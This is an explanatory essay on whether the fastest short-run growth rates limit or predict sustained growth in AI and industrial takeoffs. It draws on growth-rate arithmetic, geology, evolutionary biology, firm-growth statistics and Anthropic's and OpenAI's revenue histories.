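# Do peak short-run growth rates bound sustained long-run rates in technological takeoffs?

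## The question and the rates it compares

A technological takeoff is a change from slow to much faster growth in a technology, an economy or the capabilities of artificial intelligence (AI). People who try to forecast one often start with the fastest growth observed over a few months or years, and treat it either as an upper limit on sustained growth or as a sign of how fast sustained growth will be. If a quantity tripled in one quarter and kept up that pace, it would grow 81-fold in a year (3 × 3 × 3 × 3) and about 3.5 billion-fold in five years. A business that began with yearly sales of one million dollars would then be selling many times what the whole world now produces. The pace therefore has to fall, but we can't tell from the burst alone whether growth over the next five years will average 10% a year, 100%, or more.

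Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, has had such a burst. In April 2026 it reported run-rate revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) above $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) put the figure at about $81 billion by 31 October. That growth was still very fast by ordinary standards, but much slower than before. At the earlier pace, run-rate revenue would have passed $350 billion by then.

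### Measuring growth

Percentages are awkward for comparing short periods with long ones, because they do not add up. A quantity that rises 100% in one year and falls 50% in the next is back where it started, although the two percentages average out at a gain of 25%. The continuous, or logarithmic, growth rate avoids this. If a quantity goes from Q₁ to Q₂ over t years, its growth rate is

g = ln(Q₂ / Q₁) / t

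where ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling in one year and halving in the next gives +0.693 and −0.693, which sum to zero, as they should. "Growth rate" means this number, per year, unless a percentage over a stated period stands in its place. The doubling time, which is the time a quantity takes to double, equals 0.693 divided by the growth rate. For the quantity that triples in a quarter, g is 1.099 divided by 0.25, or 4.39 per year, and the doubling time is a little under two months.

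| Increase over one year | Continuous growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.020 | 35 years |
| 10% | 0.095 | 7.3 years |
| 30% | 0.262 | 2.6 years |
| 41% | 0.347 | 2 years |
| 100% | 0.693 | 1 year |
| 123% | 0.80 | 10.4 months |
| 900% | 2.30 | 3.6 months |
| 8,000% (81-fold) | 4.39 | 1.9 months |

The first two columns of the table are nearly equal in the top rows and diverge further down. A logarithmic growth rate of 1.0 per year is an annual increase of 172%, which is easy to get wrong when one forecaster uses percentages and another uses logarithms.

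Four reference rates help place the rows. Clancy and Besiroglu, in *The Great Inflection*, a 2023 debate about AI and economic growth, put twentieth-century growth in output per head at 2% a year. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a review by a research group that studies AI trends, sets the threshold for "explosive" growth at 30% a year, roughly ten times the current rate in rich economies. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) notes that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled about every two years. *The AI industrial explosion* (2026), an essay series on how quickly a fully automated economy could reproduce its own machines, calculates a rate of about 0.8 per year when those machines work intensively.

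A growth rate also needs a window, the length of time it covers. A rate "per year" need not be measured over a year, just as a car can travel at 100 kilometres per hour for ten minutes. Anthropic's run rate, for instance, is based partly on usage fees from the past 28 days multiplied by 13, as Ehsan explains, so one strong month changes it far more than it changes a full year's sales.

The short-run peak is the highest growth rate in any window of a stated short length, and the sustained rate is the average growth rate over a period many times longer than that window. Suppose a firm triples its sales in one quarter, and sales then stay flat for the rest of five years. Its peak is 4.39 per year with a quarterly window and 1.10 with a one-year window. Its sustained rate over the five years is 0.22, or about 25% a year. All three rates are correct, but they measure growth over different lengths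 of time, so comparing the 4.39 with another firm's five-year average is a mistake even if both figures are accurate.

The last definition needs more judgement. A growth regime is a period in which the same process and the same limits govern growth. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold. That is about 0.066 per year, or a doubling every ten or eleven years, and it reflects how fast a country can educate, hire and pay people. Copies of an AI program are limited mainly by the number of chips available and how efficiently the program uses them. Chan and colleagues estimate that after full automation of AI research, even today's pace of efficiency improvement would enlarge the automated workforce 100-fold within months or years. The seventy-year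 record of human researchers, even if accurate, may therefore be a poor guide to how fast the automated workforce would grow.

It can be hard for people living through a change in growth regime to recognize it, because a single record-breaking stretch looks much like a good run under the old regime. A contributor to the discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* imagines US output doubling in 15 years, roughly the fastest it ever has, and then doubling again in seven. The growth rate rises from 0.046 to 0.099 per year. By the contributor's account, an observer would begin to suspect a new, faster mode of growth only at the end of the seven-year doubling.

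### Three claims about bursts

Arguments about peaks and sustained rates tend to run together claims that need quite different support.

The *arithmetical claim* is that within one finished history, the long-run average growth rate cannot exceed the fastest short-run rate. This is true because the long-run average is itself an average of growth in the short windows that make it up. Someone in 2026 who wants to bound average growth from 2026 to 2031 would need the growth rate of the fastest quarter in that period, which may not have happened yet. A historian can therefore rely on this bound, but a forecaster gets almost nothing from it without some reason to think that the fastest quarter is already in the past.

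The *ceiling claim* adds the forecast that no future sustained rate will exceed the best burst seen so far. Unlike the arithmetical claim, it can be false, and it depends on the old regime continuing or on any new regime being no faster. It fails most clearly if the growth rate itself keeps rising. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes exponential growth, which has a constant growth rate, from faster-than-exponential growth, in which the rate climbs past every fixed level, including earlier records, for as long as the pattern continues. Ord does not expect any such pattern to continue forever, so the practical question is how far the rate climbs before something stops it.

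Forecasters rely on the ceiling claim more often than they state it. OpenAI reportedly projected that its sales would grow from $13 billion in 2025 to $100 billion by 2028 or 2029. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI compared this projection with the fastest any US company had grown from $10 billion to $100 billion, which was seven years. The comparison is a reasonable basis for asking for stronger evidence, but it implies a ceiling only if one also assumes that nothing about OpenAI's circumstances could let it grow faster than the earlier companies did.

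Clancy and Besiroglu debate whether AI that can do most or all of the tasks people do now would raise growth to at least ten times the past century's rate for a decade or more. Besiroglu gives this a 65% chance and Clancy 10 to 20%. Clancy points out that 20% growth for ten years would compress about 90 years of ordinary progress into a decade, and that US growth stayed near 2% through electrification, the chemical revolution and the arrival of computers. Besiroglu replies that growth is much faster now than before the industrial revolution, and that several East Asian economies grew at double-digit rates while catching up with richer ones. The US record is decent evidence that a technology can transform daily life without raising the long-run growth rate. It is weaker evidence about a technology that replaces human labour in most or all tasks, since no earlier technology did that, and Clancy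 concedes that faster growth is possible. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, also thinks it is possible. It argues that growth has risen greatly over history and that, without a good understanding of why, it would be strange to rule out another rise.

The *predictive claim* is that the size of a burst predicts the sustained rate that follows. In the strong version, the sustained rate is a stable fraction of the peak. In the weak version, bigger bursts tend to come before faster long-run growth. Either version would be useful to a forecaster, but neither follows from the ceiling claim. If every burst, large or small, gave way to growth of about 5% a year, past peaks would be reliable ceilings, but their size would not help predict the sustained rate. The ceiling claim doesn't follow from the predictive claim either, because sustained growth could always settle at one and a half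 times the previous era's peak, which would make the peak a good predictor but not a ceiling.

It also matters whether the evidence is how fast growth peaks or how long it lasts. In Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*, each further quarter of very fast revenue growth at the leading AI companies counts as important evidence about AI's trajectory, and the open question is when, if ever, that growth will start to slow. This inference rests on duration. A quarterly growth rate that holds for eight quarters is also the two-year average, so it supports a forecast in a way that a single very fast quarter does not.

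The claims also need different tests. A single case in which a later sustained rate exceeds an earlier peak refutes the ceiling claim as a universal rule, although the rule might still be a rough guide if such cases are rare. Testing the predictive claim requires many cases, including bursts of growth that faded and were forgotten. Firms, semiconductors, wartime factories, animal populations and whole economies provide different kinds of evidence, and a case that supports one of the three claims may count against another.

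### Software loops and industrial explosions

In current debates, the takeoff people most want to bound is one driven by AI. In AI R&D automation, AI systems do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. If they do enough of it, a software feedback loop can form, in which better AI software does more AI research, which yields better software, on a fixed stock of chips. Software here includes training methods, data and ways of running a model more efficiently. Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" for the extreme outcome, an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

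An industrial explosion is a feedback loop in physical production, in which machines build more machines. Forethought, the research group that uses the term, describes robot factories that build more and better robot factories. The factories would need to reproduce themselves only as a group, without human labour, by making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so no single robot would have to copy itself.

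The two loops differ in generation time, Ord's term for how long one trip around a loop takes. If each trip multiplies capability by a factor m and takes τ years, the growth rate is ln(m)/τ. A loop that doubles capability every three months grows at 2.77 per year, while one that doubles it every two years grows at 0.35. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the main delay in the software loop at about three months, the time needed to train a leading new model, with smaller improvements arriving sooner. New chip designs take many months to go through existing factories, and new chip factories take years to build. A developer can run millions of copies of a powerful model almost as soon as it is trained, but manufacturing millions of copies of a perfected robot would still take years.

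Forethought expects the industrial explosion to start later and proceed more slowly at first, because physical work is more varied, there is less data on how people do it, and robots improve less quickly than AI software. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. The two loops would still affect each other, since machines that build machines could also supply the software loop with more chips and electricity. But a limit on how fast factories can multiply would not limit how fast software can improve on existing chips, and a forecast of "takeoff speed" alone can leave unclear which of the two is meant.

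People want an upper bound on growth rates largely because they need to prepare, and with a credible bound planners would know what they can safely leave out. If a capability doubles every year, it quadruples during the two years a law might take to pass. If it doubles every two months, it doubles twelve times in that period, growing by a factor of about 4,000. Chan and colleagues argue that governments must prepare in advance because progress during an intelligence explosion would outrun normal policymaking. Forethought adds that a fast enough industrial explosion could give the leading country a decisive economic and military advantage.

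Past growth is one place to look for such a bound, but it can suggest a different answer from a direct study of the limits. Epoch AI gives some weight to the observation that past accelerations ran into obstacles fairly quickly, but it finds a lot of room when it examines particular obstacles, including perhaps a thousandfold expansion in energy use. The alternative is to calculate a ceiling from how production works. *The AI industrial explosion* does this with data on what each US industry needs from the others, and finds that a fully automated economy could double in about a year. However, the calculation holds today's production methods fixed, and the essay calls its result a conservative lower bound for anyone who expects AI to improve those methods too.

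## When arithmetic makes the peak a ceiling, and how noise inflates peaks

The arithmetical claim, that a finished history cannot have grown faster on average than it did in its fastest short window, has a short proof. Take a quantity Q and divide a period into n windows of equal length w, each starting where the last one ends. If Qᵢ is the quantity at the end of window i, the growth rate in that window is

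gᵢ = ln(Qᵢ / Qᵢ₋₁) / w

The logarithm turns the ratio into a difference, ln Qᵢ − ln Qᵢ₋₁. When we add up all the windows, every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. That leaves

G = ln(Qₙ / Q₀) / (nw) = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

The sustained rate G is the simple average of the window rates, so it can't exceed the largest of them. It equals the largest only if the growth rate was the same in every window. This holds for any positive quantity, whatever made it grow.

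The peak rate is guaranteed to be at least as high as the average only if the period contains a whole number of windows. Suppose a firm's sales double in the first week of an 18-month period, stay flat, and double again in the last week. Any 12-month window includes at most one of the doublings, so the highest one-year log growth rate is 0.693. Over the full 18 months sales quadruple, so the average rate is 1.386 / 1.5, or 0.924 per year, a third higher than the peak.

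If a quantity never falls, its average growth rate over 1.5 windows can exceed the peak rate by at most a third. Two overlapping windows cover the whole period, so total growth is at most twice the best window's growth, and the average is at most 2/1.5, or 4/3, of the peak. By the same reasoning, the average over 10.5 windows is at most 11/10.5 of the peak, an excess of under 5%. The excess can be larger if the quantity falls sharply in the middle of the period, because every window then includes the fall but only one of the rises. This exception matters when comparing a best year with an 18-month average, but hardly matters when comparing a best quarter with a ten-year average.

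The proof covers only one quantity, for one unit, over one period that has already ended. One company's fastest year therefore doesn't limit another company's growth, and the peak growth rate of one quantity doesn't limit the growth of a related quantity. If the number of chips running AI systems grows at 0.5 per year and the work each chip does grows at 0.7, the total work grows at 1.2, because the growth rates of two multiplied factors add. The peak growth rate of chips alone therefore doesn't bound the growth of total work.

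### Why the best window overstates the sustained rate

The proof establishes that the sustained rate is at or below the peak, but not how far below. The gap can be large even when the underlying growth rate never changes. For example, an economy's growth each year might be an independent random draw from a normal distribution with a mean of 3% and a standard deviation of 4%. (Percentages in these examples are continuous rates, so 3% means 0.03 per year.) The best year in a century will typically show growth of about 13%, and the best of the ten decades will average about 5% a year.

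Those figures come from a simple formula:

expected peak = μ + c(n) × σ / √w

Here μ is the mean growth rate, σ the standard deviation of yearly growth, w the window length in years, and n the number of windows. The factor c(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The square root appears because good and bad years partly cancel out over a longer window.

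| Window | Windows in a century | Standard deviation of the annualized rate | Expected best window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 1,200 | 13.9% | 49% |
| Quarter | 400 | 8% | 27% |
| Year | 100 | 4% | 13% |
| Decade | 10 | 1.3% | 5% |
| Century | 1 | 0.4% | 3% |

Every row describes the same economy. Its best month, as an annual rate, is about 16 times its sustained rate.

Doubling σ to 8% raises the expected best year from 13% to 23%. A longer record has a much smaller effect. With σ at 4%, the expected best year in a thousand years of data is only 16%. Real growth data often contain more extreme years than a normal distribution would produce, so actual peaks may be further above the average than these estimates.

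Independence is probably the least realistic assumption here. Growth is often autocorrelated, meaning that one year's growth tends to resemble the previous year's or to offset it. If the correlation between neighbouring years is 0.5 and halves with each further year apart, the best year is still near 13%, but the best decade rises from 5% to about 6% because good years now cluster. With a correlation of −0.5, the best decade falls to about 4%. Sales growth can be negatively correlated in this way when a discount leads customers to buy in December instead of January.

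In a mouse-breeding experiment, the mean rate of change stayed steady over longer intervals while the noise shrank. Gingerich (2001), in *Rates of evolution on the time scale of the evolutionary process*, reanalysed D. S. Falconer's experiment, which bred six lines of mice for large body size over 23 generations. The mean response was about 0.11 standard deviations of body size per generation, whether Gingerich calculated it over one, two or three generations. But the spread of the individual rates fell from 0.385 over one generation to 0.212 over two. If the variation had been independent from one generation to the next, the spread would have fallen only to 0.272, so some of the apparent bursts must have reversed in the following generation. If the 138 single-generation rates were normally distributed, the fastest would be about 1.1 standard deviations per generation, ten times the rate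 the lines sustained.

Measurement error reverses itself completely. A reading that is too high at the end of one window raises measured growth in that window and lowers it by the same amount in the next. If each reading is typically off by 5%, the difference between two readings is typically off by about 7%. That error shifts the growth rate by only 0.014 per year over a five-year window, but by 0.85 per year over a one-month window, which on its own would look like a doubling time of ten months.

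### Picking winners

Searching across many companies, countries or technologies inflates the peak, just as searching across many years does. Suppose 1,000 companies each have an underlying growth rate of 10% and a yearly standard deviation of 20%. The fastest in any one year will grow by about 75%, but its expected growth the next year is 10%, the same as for the other 999. Over 40 years, the search covers 40,000 company-years, and the expected record is above 90%.

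This is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by less extreme ones. Growth rates of companies and of whole countries both do it. Real companies do differ, of course, so part of an exceptional rate may last. Let m be the average underlying rate across companies, τ the standard deviation of those underlying rates, and s the standard deviation of the noise in one window. If a company shows growth x, the best estimate of its underlying rate is

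m + B(x − m), where B = τ² / (τ² + s²)

B, the shrinkage factor, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose underlying rates vary around 10% with a standard deviation of 5%, and yearly noise is again 20%. Then B is 25 / 425, or about 0.06, and a company that grew 75% in one year has an estimated underlying rate of about 14%. Averaging over five years reduces the noise to about 9% and raises B to 0.24, so a company that averaged 40% over five years has a higher estimated rate, 17%.

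The formula supports the weak version of the predictive claim. If companies' underlying growth rates differ at all, bigger bursts will on average be followed by somewhat faster growth. The formula counts against the strong version, because the ratio of sustained rate to peak changes with the noise and the window.

The formula also assumes that the company belongs to the population from which the forecaster estimated m and τ. That is usually reasonable for a company in an ordinary industry, but when a company sells something with no close precedent, the optimist and the sceptic disagree about whether it belongs. Shrinking its growth towards the historical average assumes that it does.

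### Rates that fall as the window lengthens

Geologists found a similar dependence on window length in rates of sediment accumulation. Thickness adds up from layer to layer just as logarithmic growth adds up from year to year, so the same arithmetic applies. In 1981 the geologist Peter Sadler compiled nearly 25,000 accumulation rates and found that the mean rate fell steadily as the time span lengthened. He attributed this mainly to unsteady, discontinuous sedimentation, and less to measurement error and the compaction of older layers.

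*Time Not Our Time* (Paola, Ganti and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a basin that fills at one kilometre per million years, so that 20 metres of river sandstone represent 20,000 years. The rock consists of about a hundred beds left by migrating dunes, and each dune would have taken less than four hours to pass. The sandstone therefore records under 400 hours of deposition. During those hours, sand piled up at more than 400,000 times the sustained rate.

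Researchers summarize the pattern by plotting the logarithm of the rate against the logarithm of the time span and measuring the slope. De Lisle and Svensson (2025), in *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships*, explain that this slope equals the slope of log total change against log time span, minus one. If change accumulates steadily, the rate slope is 0. If it accumulates like a random walk, in which each step is independent of the last, typical change grows with the square root of time and the rate slope is −1/2. If the amount of change does not depend on the time span, the rate slope is −1. For river deposits, Paola and colleagues give a rate slope of −0.585, so a window ten times as long yields a rate about a quarter as high.

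Gingerich described a version of this in evolutionary biology in 1983. *Fluctuating selection* reports a slope of about −1 for spans of up to ten million generations, which means species typically differ from their ancestors by about as much after a short interval as after a very long one.

Measured rates of change in human artefacts also fall as the interval gets longer. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, collected 573 rates of change in the dimensions of artefacts such as arrowheads, pottery and clay pipes. A typical dimension changes by 2.2% over one year and by about 42% over a thousand years, which is 0.035% a year.

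| What changes | Slope | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mice bred for large size | −0.24 | Gingerich |
| Number of genera in fossil lineages | −0.24 | De Lisle and Svensson |
| Thickness of river deposits | −0.585 | Paola and colleagues |
| Dimensions of human artefacts | −0.60 | Perreault |
| Animal body form | −0.79 | Perreault |
| Mice bred without selection | −0.84 | Gingerich |
| Vertebrate body size | −1.02 | De Lisle and Svensson |

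The two groups of mice are the most useful comparison because they came from the same experiment. The rate depended only weakly on the length of the window in the group under steady selection in one direction, while most of the short-run change cancelled out in the group without such selection.

Researchers still disagree about what causes the steeper slopes. A rate is change divided by time, so a plot of rate against time has time on both axes, which alone can create a strong relationship. O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates*, argue that this effect, combined with errors that don't grow with time, accounts for nearly all of the pattern in biology. They split each of 5,886 rates of body-size evolution into an amount of change and a length of time, then shuffled the amounts at random, so a change that took one summer might be paired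 with 98 million years. A curve fitted to the real data explained 86.9% of the variation in the real rates, while curves fitted to the shuffled data explained 85.6% of that same variation on average.

This result shows that the usual plot contains very little information about how change accumulates, but I think it is weaker evidence that measurement error is the cause.

De Lisle and Svensson simulated a trait that natural selection holds near an optimum, with no measurement error, and still got a slope of about −1. Real change that keeps reversing looks the same on this plot as fluctuating measurement error. O'Meara and Beaulieu themselves note that the wide scatter among rates over equal intervals could come from either.

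The case for a physical cause is stronger for sediment. In *Sedimentation Rates, Observation Span, and the Problem of Spurious Correlation*, Schlager, Marsal and colleagues (1998) avoided having time on both axes by fitting thickness directly against time, separately for short, medium and long spans. For sand and mud deposits, the rate was about 152 millimetres a year over spans of up to a century, 0.31 millimetres over spans of 100 to 100,000 years, and 0.11 millimetres over longer ones. The rate therefore still falls over longer spans when thickness is not divided by time before fitting, although the team calls its estimate of the trend very crude. Regression also cannot remove selection bias, and McShea and Raup (1986) argue that the published rates are a significantly biased sample.

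The cause matters to a forecaster because better measurement would remove errors but not pauses and reversals. But in both cases, a rate from a short window is a poor guide to a long one. The safest remedy, which O'Meara and Beaulieu recommend, is to compare windows of equal length. Otherwise growth can seem to speed up towards the present because recent records are more detailed. Perreault suggests that this partly explains why technology appears to change faster in recent archaeological periods. Similarly, Harmon, Pennell and colleagues (2021) argue in *Causes and Consequences of Apparent Timescaling Across All Estimated Evolutionary Rates* that a genuine acceleration of evolution towards the present is unlikely to explain the pattern, since short intervals deep in the fossil record also show high rates.

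Using one of these slopes to convert a peak in sales or computing power into a sustained rate would be a mistake, because many of the biological and archaeological compilations ignore the direction of change, whereas a growing technology has a trend, which does not shrink as the window lengthens. Paola and colleagues describe the equivalent in sediment, where the measured rate stops falling once the accumulated thickness exceeds the size of the fluctuations, and then stays near the long-run average. In the imaginary economy with 3% growth and 4% noise, the trend exceeds a typical fluctuation in windows longer than about two years.

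Short windows can also understate rates. Paola and colleagues cite erosion studies in which the measured rate rises with the time span, because a few years of observation usually miss the rare, large events that move much of the material. Broader compilations of erosion rates show the more familiar decline, so this isn't the general rule. But a short growth record could miss a rare surge in the same way, and its peak would then be too low to be a ceiling.

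### Checking a claimed peak

Before using a growth record as a ceiling or a predictor, a forecaster should ask five questions about it.

1. How long was the window? For a five-year forecast of Anthropic's revenue, the rate over the ten months to the end of October 2026, roughly 2.6 per year, is a better starting point than the faster rate of the first few months, and ten months is still a short window.
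2. How many candidates did the search cover? The count should include every company and every period that could have supplied the record, including companies that later failed. Overlapping windows add less than separate ones, but they do add.
3. How noisy is the quantity over windows of that length? If the record is no higher than the formula for the expected peak would give for a constant underlying rate, it is no evidence of unusual growth.
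4. How large was the quantity at the start? Random variation in a count of N independent customers is roughly 1/√N of the total, so it is about 20% for a firm with 25 customers and 1% for a firm with 10,000. One large contract can double a very small company.
5. Did the growth draw down a stock, such as idle machines, unsold goods or a waiting list? A factory running at 40% of capacity can raise its output 2.5-fold without installing anything. If it does so in a year, its growth rate is 0.92, and it will need new capacity to grow at all in the next.

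## Firms: why the fastest growth rarely lasts

A young firm's spectacular quarter often comes from working through a waiting list of customers. The growth looks like rising demand, although much of the demand already existed and was unmet. A small starting size also helps, because one large contract can double sales.

Renting capacity or raising prices can also produce a burst of growth. A company can rent machines faster than it can build them, usually at a higher cost. Anthropic did this with computing power in the third quarter of 2026. It said that short-term commitments cost significantly more than multi-year deals, and that this was the main reason it swung from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). A price rise lifts revenue at once without any extra output, and a price cut lowers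 revenue unless it brings in enough new business. Lower prices and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

Growth slows when these sources run out. A firm with 2% of its market can grow tenfold by taking customers from rivals, but a firm with 40% can grow at most 2.5-fold that way, and after that it can grow only as fast as the market. High profits attract competitors, who copy the product or undercut its price. Hiring also gets harder, and if a company doubles its staff every six months, at least half of its people have been there for less than six months. Once a firm has rented all of its suppliers' spare capacity, it has to wait for someone to build more.

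Some firms also run out of money. Daunfeldt, Halvarsson and Mihaescu (2016), in *High-Growth Firms*, studied Swedish companies between 2007 and 2010 and found that those about to grow fast had low profits and weak finances, which they suggest may be why so few keep growing.

### How often fast growth continues

*The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok, 2003) provides the most careful long-run evidence for large numbers of American firms. It covers all US-listed companies with accounts in a standard database from 1951 to 1998, about 2,900 in an average year, and measures sales growth over one, five and ten years.

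| Window | Median firm | 90th percentile | 98th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10.9% a year | 38.7% a year | 121.7% a year |
| 5 years | 10.2% a year | 22.1% a year | 40.5% a year |
| 10 years | 10.2% a year | 18.0% a year | 27.6% a year |

In continuous rates, the gap between 90th-percentile and median firm growth is 0.22 over one year, 0.10 over five and 0.07 over ten. If each year's growth were independent of the last, the gap would shrink with the square root of the number of years, which also gives 0.10 and 0.07. So most of the difference between a fast-growing firm and an ordinary one in any single year looks like luck.

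Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok also counted runs of consecutive years in which a firm's growth beat that year's median. For sales growth, 6.3% of firms had a five-year run, against 3.1% expected by chance, and 0.9% had a ten-year run, against 0.1% expected. Of the firms that had beaten the median for three years, 305 survived the next three, and 70 of those (23%) beat it in each of those years too, against 12.5% expected by chance. Past sales growth therefore helps somewhat to predict future growth.

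Profit growth showed almost no persistence. Only 3.0% of firms had five-year runs in earnings growth, slightly fewer than chance would produce. A company can keep sales rising by cutting prices, opening new stores or offering easier credit, but these tend to reduce its profit margins.

These figures slightly overstate firms' growth because they include only companies that survived for ten years, on average just 1,265. They also measure growth per share with dividends reinvested, which typically adds two or three percentage points.

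Reaching the top tenth of firms by growth is harder than beating the median, but the US runs of above-median sales growth give a rough idea of how often firms stay in the top tenth the next year. On average, 28.8% of firms beat the median two years running, against 25% by chance, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24 between one year's growth and the next. If growth rates followed a normal distribution with that correlation, about 19% of top-decile firms would repeat the following year, compared with 10% if growth in successive years were unrelated.

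Repeated high growth looks less likely in Sweden. Daunfeldt and Halvarsson (2012) used 432,689 observations of firms from 1997 to 2008 and found that the probability of repeating high growth was "very low". High-growth firms typically had declining growth rates in the three years before their burst. *The dynamics of high-growth firms*, by the Swedish agency Tillväxtanalys, compared all private firms' growth in employee numbers over three years with their growth over the previous three, and found that the two were generally negatively correlated. A correlation of −0.2 would cut the repeat rate to about 5%.

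The two countries' results conflict less than they seem to. Most private firms are small, and a small firm that hires five people in one period may need nobody in the next, so its headcount grows in steps. Sales at listed companies are smoother. Age may matter too. Preliminary work by Coad and colleagues found that sales growth was positively correlated over time in firms under five years old and negatively correlated in older ones, but they warned that the survival of the fittest young firms could explain this.

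Larger firms are even less likely to sustain fast growth. *The Base Rate Book* (Mauboussin, 2016) tabulated companies' growth by starting revenue. Its sample was the world's top 1,000 companies by market value since 1950, according to *A World of Accelerating Growth* (Chong, 2022). The Smart Investor's *A New World of Accelerating Growth* reports that 3.0% of those that started with $1.25 billion to $2 billion in inflation-adjusted revenue grew by more than 20% a year for ten years, while none that started with $50 billion did.

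Growth that no company in such a table has achieved can still be possible. Mauboussin's 2016 data contained no company that had kept up growth in the mid-teens from a base of $100 billion or more, but Amazon, which had sales of $136 billion that year, then did it. The table was still a good guide to how rare such growth was.

### A rule for the decay of growth

Data from the investment firm ICONIQ suggest that once a fast-growing software company's revenue passes $50 million, each doubling of revenue tends to cut its growth rate by a third to a half.

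Suppose a company's revenue doubles in three months, and its continuous growth rate then falls by a third with each doubling. Every doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the one before:

3 + 4.5 + 6.75 + 10.1 + 15.2 ≈ 40 months

At a constant rate, the five doublings would take 15 months. If growth fell by half each time, they would take 93 months.

The rule has a simple meaning in dollars. When the growth rate halves with each doubling, the company is adding the same amount of revenue every year. When it falls by a third, the yearly addition grows by a third each time the company doubles in size. Neither is a collapse, and the company in the example goes on growing indefinitely. But its growth is no longer exponential. After t months, its revenue is roughly

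R(t) = R(0) × (1 + t/6)^1.71

Over five years, that comes to a 60-fold increase, or an average growth rate of 0.82 per year, about 30% of the initial 2.77. A company that starts with a six-month doubling time, half the initial growth rate, averages 0.61 over the same five years. Doubling the peak rate therefore raises the five-year average by only a third. Higher peaks predict faster growth, but weakly, and the ratio of average to peak depends on the length of the forecast.

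The rule gives very different results depending on whether "growth rate" means a continuous rate or a yearly percentage, and people who quote it seldom say which they mean. Doubling every three months is growth of 1,500% a year. If that percentage falls by a third with each doubling, to 1,000%, then 667% and so on, five doublings take less than 22 months.

### Anthropic and OpenAI since 2023

The two largest AI developers are a hard test for the rule and the base rates because they have grown very fast from sizes at which most companies have slowed. Both report run-rate revenue. For Anthropic, Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) gives the figures up to spring 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) gives the July figure, which comes from documents that Bloomberg saw. Ehsan gives the last two figures,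 using the company's prospectus.

| Period | Anthropic's run rate | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.087 billion to $1 billion | 2.5 | 3.3 months |
| 2025 | $1 billion to $9 billion | 2.2 | 3.8 months |
| January to early April 2026 | $9 billion to $30 billion | 4.6 | 1.8 months |
| Early April to end of July | $30 billion to $65 billion | 2.4 | 3.4 months |
| August and September | $65 billion to $71 billion | 0.5 | 16 months |
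| October | $71 billion to $81 billion | 1.6 | 5.4 months |

On Futurum's figures, the run rate was still $87 million in January 2024, so most of the rise to $30 billion took little more than two years. People often describe the rise as 300-fold growth in three years, counting from 2023, when the run rate was about $100 million.

The last rows are noisy because they cover short periods and the July figure came from a different source than the later ones. Revenue under standard accounting rules is a less noisy measure. It was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third, so quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%. The equivalent continuous rate fell from 3.6 per year to 1.5. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that run-rate growth will slow further, possibly sharply.

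OpenAI grew more slowly and more evenly, then stopped growing. Epoch AI (2025) put its annualized revenue at $2 billion at the end of 2023 and $13 billion in August 2025, and Epoch AI's figure a year later was above $40 billion. That is a growth rate of about 1.1 per year for more than two and a half years. By the end of November 2026, annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's own target. These November figures come from a *Wall Street Journal* report based on anonymous sources, cited in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Revenue had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Two months is a short window, and OpenAI's figures are less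 certain than Anthropic's because OpenAI is still a private company.

The decay rule fits these companies poorly. If Anthropic's growth rate had fallen by a third with each doubling since January 2024, its run rate would have been only about $2 billion at the end of October 2026, and it would have taken about 29 years to reach $81 billion. It took under three years. OpenAI's growth rate hardly fell while its revenue doubled more than four times, but under the rule it would have fallen by more than 80%.

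When started at Anthropic's peak growth rate, the rule instead predicts growth that is too fast. From $30 billion in early April, with a doubling time of 1.8 months, it predicts $81 billion in early July. Anthropic didn't reach that until the end of October. A forecast that starts from the fastest stretch in a record should allow for some regression to the mean, in addition to any slowdown that comes with size.

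Base rates for large companies have been no better as ceilings on growth. According to an Epoch AI count cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI needs new scaling laws*, only seven US companies in fifty years grew from $10 billion to $100 billion in sales within ten years. Anthropic's revenue run rate was below $10 billion at the start of 2026. If it rises another 25% from its current level and stays there through 2027, the company will have made the same tenfold increase in about two years.

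If Anthropic grew by 20% a year for the next decade, its revenue would rise from $81 billion to about $500 billion. That is fewer doublings than it managed in the first ten months of 2026, yet no company in Mauboussin's sample grew by 20% a year for a decade from a base of $50 billion. Anthropic has already broken enough records that this precedent deserves less weight than usual, but market size, rivals and supply all limit a company with $81 billion in revenue more than they limited one with $9 billion.

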